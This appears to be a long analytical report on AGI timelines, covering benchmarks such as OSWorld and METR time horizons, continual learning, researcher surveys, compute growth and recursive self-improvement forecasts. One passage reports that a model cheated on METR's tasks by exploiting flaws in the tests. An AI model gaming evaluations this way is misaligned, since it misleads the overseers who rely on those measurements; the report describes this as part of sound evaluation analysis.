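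Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a version of the older OSWorld benchmark, whose tasks take a person about two minutes. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of tasks shorter than 45 minutes and none longer than 163 minutes. METR estimated that the much older Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes, mostly on software tasks. OSWorld 2.0 is a stricter test, because missing one checkpoint fails the task, but the comparison supports Patel's premise that computer use is behind.

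His explanation is that a task must be replayable as well as checkable, and live websites, unlike code repositories, don't allow mass practice. Developers can build copies of websites, but this currently takes a lot of labour. XLANG Lab, for example, built 31 websites of its own because live ones change their layout, block bots and can't be reset to an earlier state. A small team wrote about 90% of the tasks by hand, since those proposed by a language model tended to have unrealistic files, unrelated steps and loopholes. Building environments has become a business. In Kantrowitz's *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (2026), a manager at the data company Scale AI says that RL makes up more than half of its training work, up from less than a quarter six months earlier.

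Patel mentions two other possible causes. Models see much less good visual material than text in pretraining, and video fills the context faster. The visual explanation fits Opus 4.7's results better than GPT-5.5's. On tasks that need visual precision, Opus 4.7 earned 43.9% partial credit, compared with about 49% overall, while GPT-5.5 earned 51.2%, slightly above its average. GPT-5.5 did 78% of its work through code, files and software interfaces instead of the screen, and still completed only 13% of tasks. Agents more often failed because they forgot a stated constraint, missed a new message, guessed instead of asking the user, or didn't check the result. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes.

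We would expect models to lose track in this way if their context were overfull, but also if they had practised mostly on short tasks, where there is little to keep track of. The failure therefore doesn't decide between Patel's explanation and the one about context. Developers may also have just put more money into coding. Patel makes a testable prediction that computer use should improve quickly once models can build faithful copies of applications cheaply. If agents practise on thousands of copied sites and still fail on sites nobody copied, replayability was at most part of the problem.

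Patel cares more about work that can't be repeated. A court case or an election takes months and happens once, so a model can't try it a thousand times to find out which decision mattered. The model would have to learn from very few examples or transfer the skill from other training.

### Learning on the job

Patel estimates that the sample efficiency of models in training, meaning how much they learn from each example, is roughly a millionth of a human's. He also reports the reply that a developer trains a model once and every user benefits. Xiaomi's $2.6 million RL run would cost $2.60 per person if a million people used the model.

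When many users need the same skill, such as using a spreadsheet, they can share the cost of training a model to do it. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily learn this. But the training would have to suit the way her laboratory prepares its slides, so her laboratory would bear the whole cost and have to pay again for the next small task. Patel thinks most jobs are full of such tasks.

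Patel concludes that paying experts to build skills into models beforehand is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that general AI isn't close if they won't. The first claim is too strong because, as Patel partly concedes, even a model that learns quickly saves time by starting with common skills. The spending on training environments therefore doesn't show that developers expect models to remain poor learners.

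Some optimists expect long contexts to make continual learning unnecessary. A reader commenting on the essay suggests that enough varied RL could produce agents that work out an unfamiliar job as they go and keep notes in files. The reader also argues that a large group of agents could make up for poor sample efficiency. If a model needs a thousand times as much data as a person, but tens of thousands of copies are collecting it, the group can still learn faster than the person. The reader makes an exception for winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies to a thousand wars.

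Patel objects that what a model learns in its context isn't available to other users, and that no context could hold all users' experience. He also thinks compressing experience into weights helps a model find general rules. As evidence that long contexts won't be enough, he cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a model trained on short contexts can perform worse when used with long ones. Patel admits he may be reading too much into the remark.

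OSWorld 2.0 gives a better reason for doubt. In its analysis by task length, agents finished no task that took a person more than three hours, whereas six months in a job is roughly a thousand working hours. The scaffold may explain some of this weakness, since better memory handling greatly improved GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3.

Updating the weights risks erasing old skills. Xi and colleagues found little of this when they trained a model in one environment after another. Its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.32 after it learned TextCraft, and after five environments it did about as well as a model trained on all five together, though its ALFWorld and SearchQA scores fell more over long sequences. But in Liu and colleagues' runs, WebShop performance fell by more than half. Their model had only begun to learn WebShop, while Xi and colleagues trained theirs until it stopped improving,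 so thoroughly learned skills may be harder to erase.

Continual learning would also involve far more than five rounds of training. The drop from 86.5 to 86.32 is about 0.2% and may be due to chance. If every daily update reduced an old skill by 0.2%, 48% of it would remain after a year. Developers could avoid this by updating less often and mixing in old tasks. Millidge has made a proposal similar to Patel's, in which agents would learn in separate jobs and the developer would periodically distill what they had learned into one central model.

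### Covering more tasks or generalizing better

A developer can make a model more broadly useful by training it on more kinds of task or by improving its performance on the kinds it wasn't trained on. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds, and the model scores 80% on the 200 it was trained on and 30% on the rest, for an average of 40%. Training it on 100 more kinds would raise the average to 45%. Raising its score on the 800 untrained kinds from 30% to about 36% would have the same effect on the average. A benchmark that samples from all 1,000 kinds would show the same gain in both cases, but only the second would help a biologist whose task is in no developer's training set.

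In the September discussion with Patel, Millidge said that coverage alone might produce models that are extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or training environment, but persistently worse at real work. He considered this outcome unlikely.

Researchers could test whether RL improves generalization or only adds coverage by training copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments with the same total compute. They would reserve whole kinds of task for testing, with tools and interfaces that appear nowhere in training. If RL only adds coverage, scores on the reserved tasks will stay flat as the number of environments grows. If it improves generalization, scores will rise and the model will need fewer examples to learn a reserved task. Measuring the number of examples needed matters because a first-try score can rise just from better formatting.

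Xi and colleagues' results show only the beginning of such a curve. Training on WebShop alone raised the TextCraft score by 7 points, and training on WebShop and then a second environment raised it by 10 to 16. But adding BabyAI after TextCraft lowered the WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0, below that of the untrained model. Reversing the order of two training environments could change the score on a third by almost 16 points, so reliable results would need many more combinations. Their largest mixture contained all five environments, which left no untrained environment to test on.

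## What researchers say in interviews and surveys

The leading developers may already know whether RL transfers better as they add training environments, because they can run that experiment without publishing it. Their researchers' opinions could therefore reflect information that outsiders lack. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review, describes the main disagreement as whether existing architectures need only more compute and data to reach general AI, or fundamentally new approaches are required. But people use the word "scaling" for several things, so it helps to ask what each person thinks is missing.

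### More of the current methods

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks scaling will continue to work. In a talk at Stanford in mid-2026, he called betting against it "quite misguided", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. He argued mostly from history, saying that researchers kept announcing limits and larger models kept passing them. He also cited a mathematical conjecture that an OpenAI model had recently disproved, as evidence that language models can find new knowledge. He conceded that they still seem much worse than people at very long tasks that need good judgment. The Decoder adds that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had recently made similar remarks about scaling.

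Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told an interviewer that better pretraining "makes all the other steps much easier" because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes while it learns from its own attempts, R&D World reports. Shen and colleagues' chess models and Cursor's Composer 2 showed the same pattern. Brockman also puts OpenAI 70 to 80% of the way to AGI, by which he means a system that could handle almost any intellectual task people do on a computer but would still fail at some simple things. Hassabis's definition, which covers nearly every cognitive task, is harder to meet.

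Neither man claims that pretraining is enough by itself, and few people now do. The laboratories' spending on RL environments, which Patel describes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, would make little sense if pretraining were enough. In the 2026 review, the optimistic camp's methods also include tool use, retrieval and step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning models and tool use arrived after GPT-4, and *AGI, ASI, A\*I* (2026), a post on the mathematician John D. Cook's blog, asks where the field would be if researchers had decided three years earlier that they needed nothing more. The claim that current methods are enough therefore covers more methods in 2026 than it did in 2023.

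### Scale and something more

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and has since left, called the years from 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling. Transformer quotes him as saying the field has now returned to the age of research, "just with big computers". He no longer expects large computers to produce the next advance without new ideas.

According to *AGI, ASI, A\*I*, Hassabis says that Google DeepMind puts about half its effort into scaling and half into innovation. This suggests that he doubts scaling is enough, though a company that only wanted cheaper models would also look for new methods. His colleague Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads the Gemini models, says in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (May 2026) that models' reasoning is becoming more general, and that seven years ago he would probably have called today's models AGI. But he thinks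 they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

People often place Altman in this group too, because of a remark he made in February 2026 at TreeHacks, a student programming event at Stanford. He bet that "there is another new architecture to find" that would improve on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as much as the transformer improved on older LSTM networks. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, took this as an admission that general AI requires a breakthrough. Marcus contrasts the remark with Altman's claim fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

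At TreeHacks, Sam Altman predicted a better architecture but didn't say that AGI had to wait for it. He was answering a question about which undervalued area of AI might suddenly take off, and he added that models had finally become smart enough to help with the search. In the same talk, he told second-year students that they would graduate into a world with AGI, according to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026).

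In December 2025, Sam Altman said the next big breakthrough would come when AI systems gain "infinite, perfect memory" and can recall every detail of a user's life, according to The Independent's *OpenAI boss Sam Altman predicts next big AI breakthrough* (2025). Better memory helped GPT-6 Astra a great deal on ARC-AGI-3, but only within puzzle games. Even with perfect recall of a year at work, a model might not use that record as well as a person uses a year's experience.

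Two participants in the September discussion that Patel published were less sure what is missing. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, said each new model amazes people, and some call it AGI, but after a month or so it starts to seem dumb. He said a model's weakest skills, such as judgment and checking its own work, limit how much it helps, so a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher a hundred times more productive. Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, said the answer depends on how far transformers trained by RL are from the best learner that could run on a chip, which nobody knows.

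### A different basis

LeCun thinks language models have no intelligence. He said in May 2026 that intelligence shows when someone solves a new problem without prior training, and that stored knowledge and practised skills don't count. His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A model that predicts every pixel of a video of a falling cup must also predict the pattern on the carpet. JEPA first compresses the scene into a more abstract description and predicts only that, so it can ignore the carpet. LeCun's objection to predicting every pixel resembles Millidge's complaint about the noise in next-token prediction.

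Such a world model would let an agent compare the likely results of several actions before trying any of them. A robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 followed commands to move objects it had never seen, but Transformer notes that such planning has so far worked only for fairly short, specific tasks. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, hopes to extend this planning to abstract tasks such as launching a product in a new market.

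Transformer uses driving to illustrate the case for a new approach. Its reporter qualified for a licence after 50 hours of supervised driving, whereas Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation. The comparison is a little unfair, because a teenager has already spent years learning how objects and people move. It is also weak evidence against language models in particular, because Waymo's system isn't one and still needs far more practice than a person. Replacing the language model therefore won't by itself make a system learn quickly.

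Sutton objects that language models learn mainly from human text, and not from the consequences of their own actions, a point he and Silver made in 2025. His essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that general methods backed by large amounts of computation usually beat attempts to build in human knowledge. Many people cite the essay in favour of scaling, but in Sutton's view a model that imitates human writing is relying on human knowledge. Patel (2025), in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, says he understood Sutton's view better after their conversation, and doesn't read the essay as simple advice to use more compute.

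Sutton has since written to Marcus to praise his criticism of language models. Sutton's support for general learning methods never required him to support language models, though R&D World calls his praise a reversal. The two men want opposite remedies. Sutton would build in less human knowledge and let the agent find things out, while Marcus thinks a mind has different parts that work in different ways and that AI needs a similar structure. He favours hybrids that combine neural networks with symbolic methods (explicit rules and logic), because networks often fail on problems unlike their training data. His favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins and other molecules. It shows how useful a specialized system can be, but it is weaker evidence for the value of symbolic methods because it is largely a neural network.

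Some agents are already partly hybrid. When Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician worked on the tiling question, a neural network chose the approach and symbolic logic software did the deduction. Marcus could count this as support for his view, while Altman could see it as a language model using a tool. The remaining disagreement is whether the symbolic part belongs in the scaffold or in the model's basic design.

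Even the critics would keep much of the present technology. According to Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, LeCun expects the first general AI to use deep learning, though not language models, and Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. Nearly everyone also thinks AI needs to learn from experience. Vinyals and Patel consider this a missing part of today's models, while Sutton would make it the foundation.

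### Surveys about methods

Most surveys of AI researchers ask when general AI will arrive, but two recent ones also asked whether current methods can produce it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field. The news site Cybernews ran the other survey, whose results appear in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

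| | AAAI | Cybernews |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published March 2025 | 1–9 October 2026 |
| Respondents | 475 in the whole survey | 103 |
| Who they were | 67% in academia, 19% in corporate research, about 20% students | People who had published or contributed to AI papers |
| Question | Will "scaling up current AI approaches" yield AGI? | Are current methods enough for AGI? |
| Doubtful answers | 76% "unlikely" or "very unlikely" | 52.4% say it needs a fundamental breakthrough |
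| Other answers | 24% | 26.2% say they might be enough, 19.4% say they are |

The AAAI result reached many readers through headlines such as The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, but the question covered all current approaches, not only language models. AAAI prepared the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, so "current" referred to a time when reasoning models were new and developers used much less RL. A respondent could have been right that scaling the methods of 2024 wouldn't produce AGI and still think that the methods of 2026 might.

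The drop from 76% to 52.4% isn't good evidence that researchers have changed their minds. The questions differ, and Cybernews offered "might be enough" as a middle option. Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about ten points. Some respondents may also have answered inconsistently, since about 23 said AGI already exists but only 20 said current methods are enough to build it.

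AAAI respondents chose which subjects to answer questions on, so the more detailed results are less representative. Slightly over 55% of them, or about 260 people, answered the questions on reasoning. Of these, 61.8% thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. That seems to support Marcus, but 79% of the same group said reasoning was relevant to their own research. It is also unclear what half would mean for a language model that writes a program and runs it. Only 31% of all respondents answered the questions on embodied AI, which studies agents with physical bodies, and three-quarters of those considered embodiment important for the future of AI research.

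The wording of a questionnaire can limit what a survey finds. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reproduces a much older questionnaire, from a survey that predates modern language models. It asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and listed neural networks and large-scale datasets as separate options, alongside Bayesian nets and swarm intelligence. The approach that has since gone furthest combines neural networks with large-scale datasets.

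### How much weight to give the testimony

Insiders sometimes see important evidence early. When Brockman praised OpenAI's latest pretraining run, the company had reportedly only just finished it, so outsiders had no results to check. But he also had a model to promote. OpenAI expected to spend about $115 billion more than it took in through 2029, according to a Reuters report cited by The Stanford Daily, and it needs investors to believe that more compute will pay off. LeCun needs investors to believe in a different approach. Sutton and Marcus have less money at stake, but each has spent decades defending the approach he recommends. University researchers, who made up most of AAAI's sample, usually can't afford frontier training runs and have a professional interest in ideas that don't need them.

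Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Altman says that language models are much worse than people at long tasks that need judgment, and Vinyals says that Gemini can't learn from experience. Neither gains anything by saying this, and both statements fit the results on OSWorld 2.0, where agents finished none of the longest tasks.

OpenAI's founders correctly predicted that scale would keep producing new abilities, while many researchers expected existing methods to level off. Their success doesn't show that pretraining alone would have kept producing them. GPT-4.5, the clearest test of a larger pretraining run, scored below the smaller o1.

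Marcus predicted that GPT-5 would disappoint, and it scored only about three points higher than o3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. His broader claim that scaling has begun to fade has less support, because progress on the index has not slowed since GPT-5, though it isn't clear how much of that progress came from scale.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, said in 2024 that language models were a dead end and that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. Afifi-Sabet repeats the criticism in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* and adds that no model has come close to mastering Chollet's benchmark. That claim is out of date, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet was criticizing models built before developers adopted large-scale RL and long reasoning, and he may have been right about their limits. But he was wrong to call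 language models a dead end, because developers got past those limits by building on them.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions, are also hard to reconcile with LeCun's view that such systems can't solve new problems. Mathematics offers similar evidence. In November 2026, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* reported that AI systems had helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. If the proof stands, language models can contribute to major discoveries, although VentureBeat says human researchers still chose the problems and came up with the initial strategies. But proofs and puzzle games can both be checked automatically, so neither result shows whether such systems can learn from a few hours of practice in the physical world, which LeCun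 doubts.

Expert panels have also erred, sometimes by expecting too little progress. In a survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute says recent results already suggest that these forecasts were substantially too low. The experts were forecasting how fast scores would rise, so an error here doesn't show that they would be wrong about which methods are sufficient for general AI capability.

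Neither camp has a clearly better forecasting record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The second group predicted 2025's results slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance.

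## How views about methods become forecast dates

To get a date, a forecaster who has decided which methods matter also has to estimate how capable AI systems are now and how fast they are improving, and decide what level of capability counts as general AI. Views about methods mostly affect the estimated rate of improvement. Someone who thinks larger pretraining runs are enough has to forecast the growth of compute. Someone who relies on reinforcement learning has to forecast its cost, and someone who thinks an idea is missing has to guess when researchers will find it.

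### Growth of compute and efficiency

Many forecasts combine training compute and the efficiency of training methods into one quantity called effective compute. If a developer uses four times as much compute, and better methods need only a third as much for the same result, effective compute grows twelvefold.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. They also list five efficiency estimates: one by Anson Ho and colleagues, a later one by Ho alone, one by Whitfill and colleagues, and two by Gundlach and colleagues for models of different sizes. The last two columns of the table show how long a tenfold increase in effective compute would take.

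| Yearly gain in efficiency | Stages covered | If compute grows 4.5-fold a year | If compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) | Pretraining of small models | 14 months | 68 months |
| 2.5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) | Pretraining of the largest models | 11 months | 30 months |
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues) | Pretraining | 11 months | 25 months |
| 3.5-fold (Whitfill and colleagues) | All stages | 10 months | 22 months |
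| 10-fold (Ho) | All stages | 7 months | 12 months |

The choice of estimate changes the pace by at most a factor of two while compute grows quickly, but it would matter far more if compute stopped growing. Even the last column may be too optimistic, because Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency gains were larger at larger scale. Some improvements may therefore help only when developers also have more compute.

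Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the compute available to AI companies, estimates that training compute grew twelvefold every two years between 2022 and 2026, mainly because spending grew sixfold. A one-gigawatt system now costs an AI company about $10 billion a year. If spending kept growing at the same rate, the largest system would cost $60 billion a year in 2028 and $360 billion in 2030. Nesov thinks spending can keep growing this fast for two or three more years at most. After that, compute would grow only about as fast as chips get cheaper.

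### METR's time horizon

Effective compute says nothing directly about what a model can do, so many forecasters extrapolate METR's time horizons instead. METR times human experts on over a hundred tasks and runs an agent six times on each. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it then fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the chance of success on a task of length t is

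P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's measurement for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from March 2026, was at least 16 hours at 50% success and about 4 hours at 80%. Taking 16 hours as exact, β is 1, and the model would complete 89% of two-hour tasks and under 1% of tasks that take 2,000 hours.

The doubling time depends on the period and the set of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A chart by Dror Poleg based on METR's results file gives 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The trend became steeper because the new tasks changed the estimates for existing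 models, lowering those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising the one for GPT-5 by 55%.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, researchers need enough tasks that the model fails. If it completes nearly all of them, the estimate depends on a handful of long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length. *How to game the METR plot* argues that solving one more task can be enough to keep a new model on the trend. METR (2026) also reported in June that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored runs in which the model cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests.

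Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new evaluations for METR in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

### From 16 hours to a year of work

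Suppose the horizon was exactly 16 hours in March 2026 and the target is a 2,000-hour task, about a year of full-time work. The target is 125 times as long, so reaching it takes about seven doublings (log₂ 125 ≈ 6.97).

| Doubling time | Date reached | A view of methods that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months throughout | Mid-2028 | RL, better base models and scaffolds keep bringing gains, and AI research assistance makes up for slower growth in compute |
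| 7 months throughout | Spring 2030 | The switch to RL and long reasoning brought a temporary burst, and the older pace returns |
| 4 months until January 2027, then 12 months | Mid-2031 | RL becomes too expensive to scale as before, and nothing replaces it |

In the last case, the horizon reaches about 90 hours by January 2027, and the remaining four and a half doublings take another four and a half years.

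The forecast date depends as much on the target as on the rate. Making the target ten times longer adds 3.3 doublings, which take 13 months at the fastest rate, 23 at the middle rate and 40 at the slowest. Forecasters who disagree about the rate will therefore disagree even more about when a longer target will be reached.

### Why task length isn't generality

Nearly all of METR's tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR compares the agent with a person who has little prior knowledge of the project. It found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

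Even within the test, length is only part of what makes a task hard. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks it always failed presumably needed something it lacked, regardless of length. A developer also can't lengthen a model's time horizon by stringing tasks together, because METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

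METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. RL is hardest to apply to these kinds of work because success is hard to define or slow to confirm.

Time horizons can be much lower on real work than on a benchmark, as records from OpenAI show. Between March and the autumn of 2026, its coding agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code to run models.

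In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that popular forecasts are far too optimistic. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal tasks and nine minutes for Google's. Estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's results would be 33 and 41 times longer. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies.

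Measuring at 80% success accounts for much of the gap. In OpenAI's data, success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so the 80% horizon is far shorter than the 50% one. Ord's formula for a declining hazard, fitted to OpenAI's two success rates, gives an 80% horizon of about ten minutes and a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours in the autumn. The 50% figure is about a seventh of METR's 16 hours, a much smaller gap than 33-fold. The same calculation gives a 50% horizon of 35 minutes in March, so the horizon doubled roughly every four months, close to the rate on METR's tests.

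If the gap and the rate persisted, real work would lag the benchmark by about a year. But this estimate is based on two groups of tasks, and Naam's slower trend covers only four months. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so neither calculation is conclusive about how fast the real horizon is growing.

### Whether AI research can speed itself up

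If AI systems improve the methods used to train their successors, progress could accelerate even with the same compute and staff. Researchers often call this recursive self-improvement, but they disagree on how strong the feedback must be to deserve the name. Cunningham and colleagues therefore define a narrower condition, self-sustaining acceleration, in which growth speeds up without any increase in outside inputs such as labour and compute. In simplified form, the condition is

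r × u × 6.5 > 1.

Here r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and u is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 6.5 comes from data on past models, in which ten times as much compute went with about 15 more points. If efficiency and research effort both triple each year, r is 1 and u must be at least 0.15, which means each extra point would have to make research about 15% more productive.

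Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold speed-up. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4), which is below the threshold.

This conclusion depends heavily on the disputed efficiency estimates. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the reported gain would be enough. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, the threshold rises to 18%. The reported gain is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold speed-up is very likely an overestimate, and a twofold speed-up would mean a gain of only 4% per point. But the gain per point seems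 to be rising, so an average over the whole period may understate the current figure. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the same researchers write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports newer evidence from METR, which studied Anthropic's internal data from August to October. METR concluded that the company's models were improving at about twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in compute wasn't the cause, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

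*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* suggests other causes of the acceleration. Much of Anthropic's public progress came from catching up with the frontier, and the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. OpenAI's figures show a smaller change. On its internal version of the Epoch index, it has gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 a year that Epoch estimates for the frontier since late 2024. Even a true doubling at Anthropic wouldn't by itself meet Cunningham and colleagues' condition, because the company's compute was still growing.

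Feedback may also help some methods more than others. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), Cunningham and Manish Shetty argue that agents can easily improve prompts and scaffolds because each test is cheap and quick. Pretraining is harder to improve because testing a change at scale is expensive. OpenAI's agents also succeeded only 29% of the time at building training and evaluation environments, which RL needs in large numbers.

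An acceleration could therefore be limited to some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms, mathematics and code, while abilities that are harder to check improve more slowly. They add that a narrow system might still discover a method of learning efficiently from experience, which would broaden progress.

### What the forecasters expect

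The AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 scenario, forecasts when two milestones will be reached. The earlier is the Automated Coder, an AI that the leading company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to give up one or the other. The later is the Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table compares the project's forecast for the Automated Coder with forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, made in April and May 2026, and from the forecasting site Metaculus, made in July.

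| Forecaster | Target | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | Median around mid-2028 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI", which must pass a few tests such as an Atari game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system", which must also be able to assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| Andrej Karpathy | AGI | About a decade away |
| Patel | An AI able to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely | In the next decade or two, as of December 2025 |
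| Superforecasters on the institute's panel | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts on the institute's panel | The same | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

AI Futures Project now gives most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. In Kokotajlo's simplest version, the speed-up is twofold today, the part above 1 doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from summer 2026, that gives spring 2028. If today's speed-up were only 1.04-fold, which Kokotajlo considers close to a lower bound, the same calculation would give spring 2030.

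The project also extrapolates time horizons and company revenue, and all three methods give similar dates. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the same people chose the parameters and admit they may have leaned towards their existing views. The model assumes that gains from data will keep pace with gains from algorithms. Eli Lifland, who helped build it, doubts this, which is partly why his own forecast is later than the model's. The forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as they technically can, so a deliberate pause could delay the date without showing that the model was wrong.

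Ord expects a noticeable slowdown from 2027, because further large increases in RL will become too expensive. Someone who accepts this would choose something like the mid-2031 case in the worked example, although Ord's argument doesn't imply a particular doubling time.

Nesov distinguishes the level of a capability from its breadth. After seeing Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, he became convinced that pretraining won't be enough for AGI even with 2026 levels of compute. He concluded from gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad that RL can produce superhuman skill, but only in the narrow areas where developers apply it. He thinks AGI would need a more general kind of RL if it is to arrive before the next level of compute, around 2029 to 2031. At that level, developers might have enough compute for RL on next-word prediction, which would apply to any text. He thinks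 continual learning wouldn't be enough on its own unless models could set up and run their own RL to add new skills.

Patel and Karpathy consider continual learning an important missing piece. Patel wrote in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that human-level continual learning may take another five to ten years. He expects it to improve gradually, as learning from examples in the context did after GPT-3. He expects AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work.

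In September 2026, Patel asked Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill what technical obstacle could still stop superintelligence from transforming the world by 2036. O'Neill described the usual argument that it will: once an agent is even slightly better than every human at AI research, a company can run hundreds of thousands of copies. But the three also raised doubts about judgment, generalization and the limits of transformers trained by RL, all of which concern how well current methods will work beyond their training tasks. Better tests of transfer could therefore change the three researchers' forecasts more than another year of benchmark gains would.

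### Disagreements about definitions and about methods

Some of these dates differ only because they are for different targets. The two Metaculus dates are from the same month but are four years apart. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Brockman said in September that people may look back and date the creation of AGI to about now, perhaps to GPT-6 Astra. The ARC Prize organizers replied that mastering their benchmark doesn't prove a system is AGI. Both sides had the same test results but disagreed about what they proved.

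Forecasts would still differ if everyone used the same definition. The AI Futures Project expects Top-Expert-Dominating AI much sooner than the institute expects its own target, even though Top-Expert-Dominating AI is stricter because it requires matching the very best experts. Brendan Halstead, another of the model's builders, gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, and considers it quite unlikely that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would take more than five years after that.

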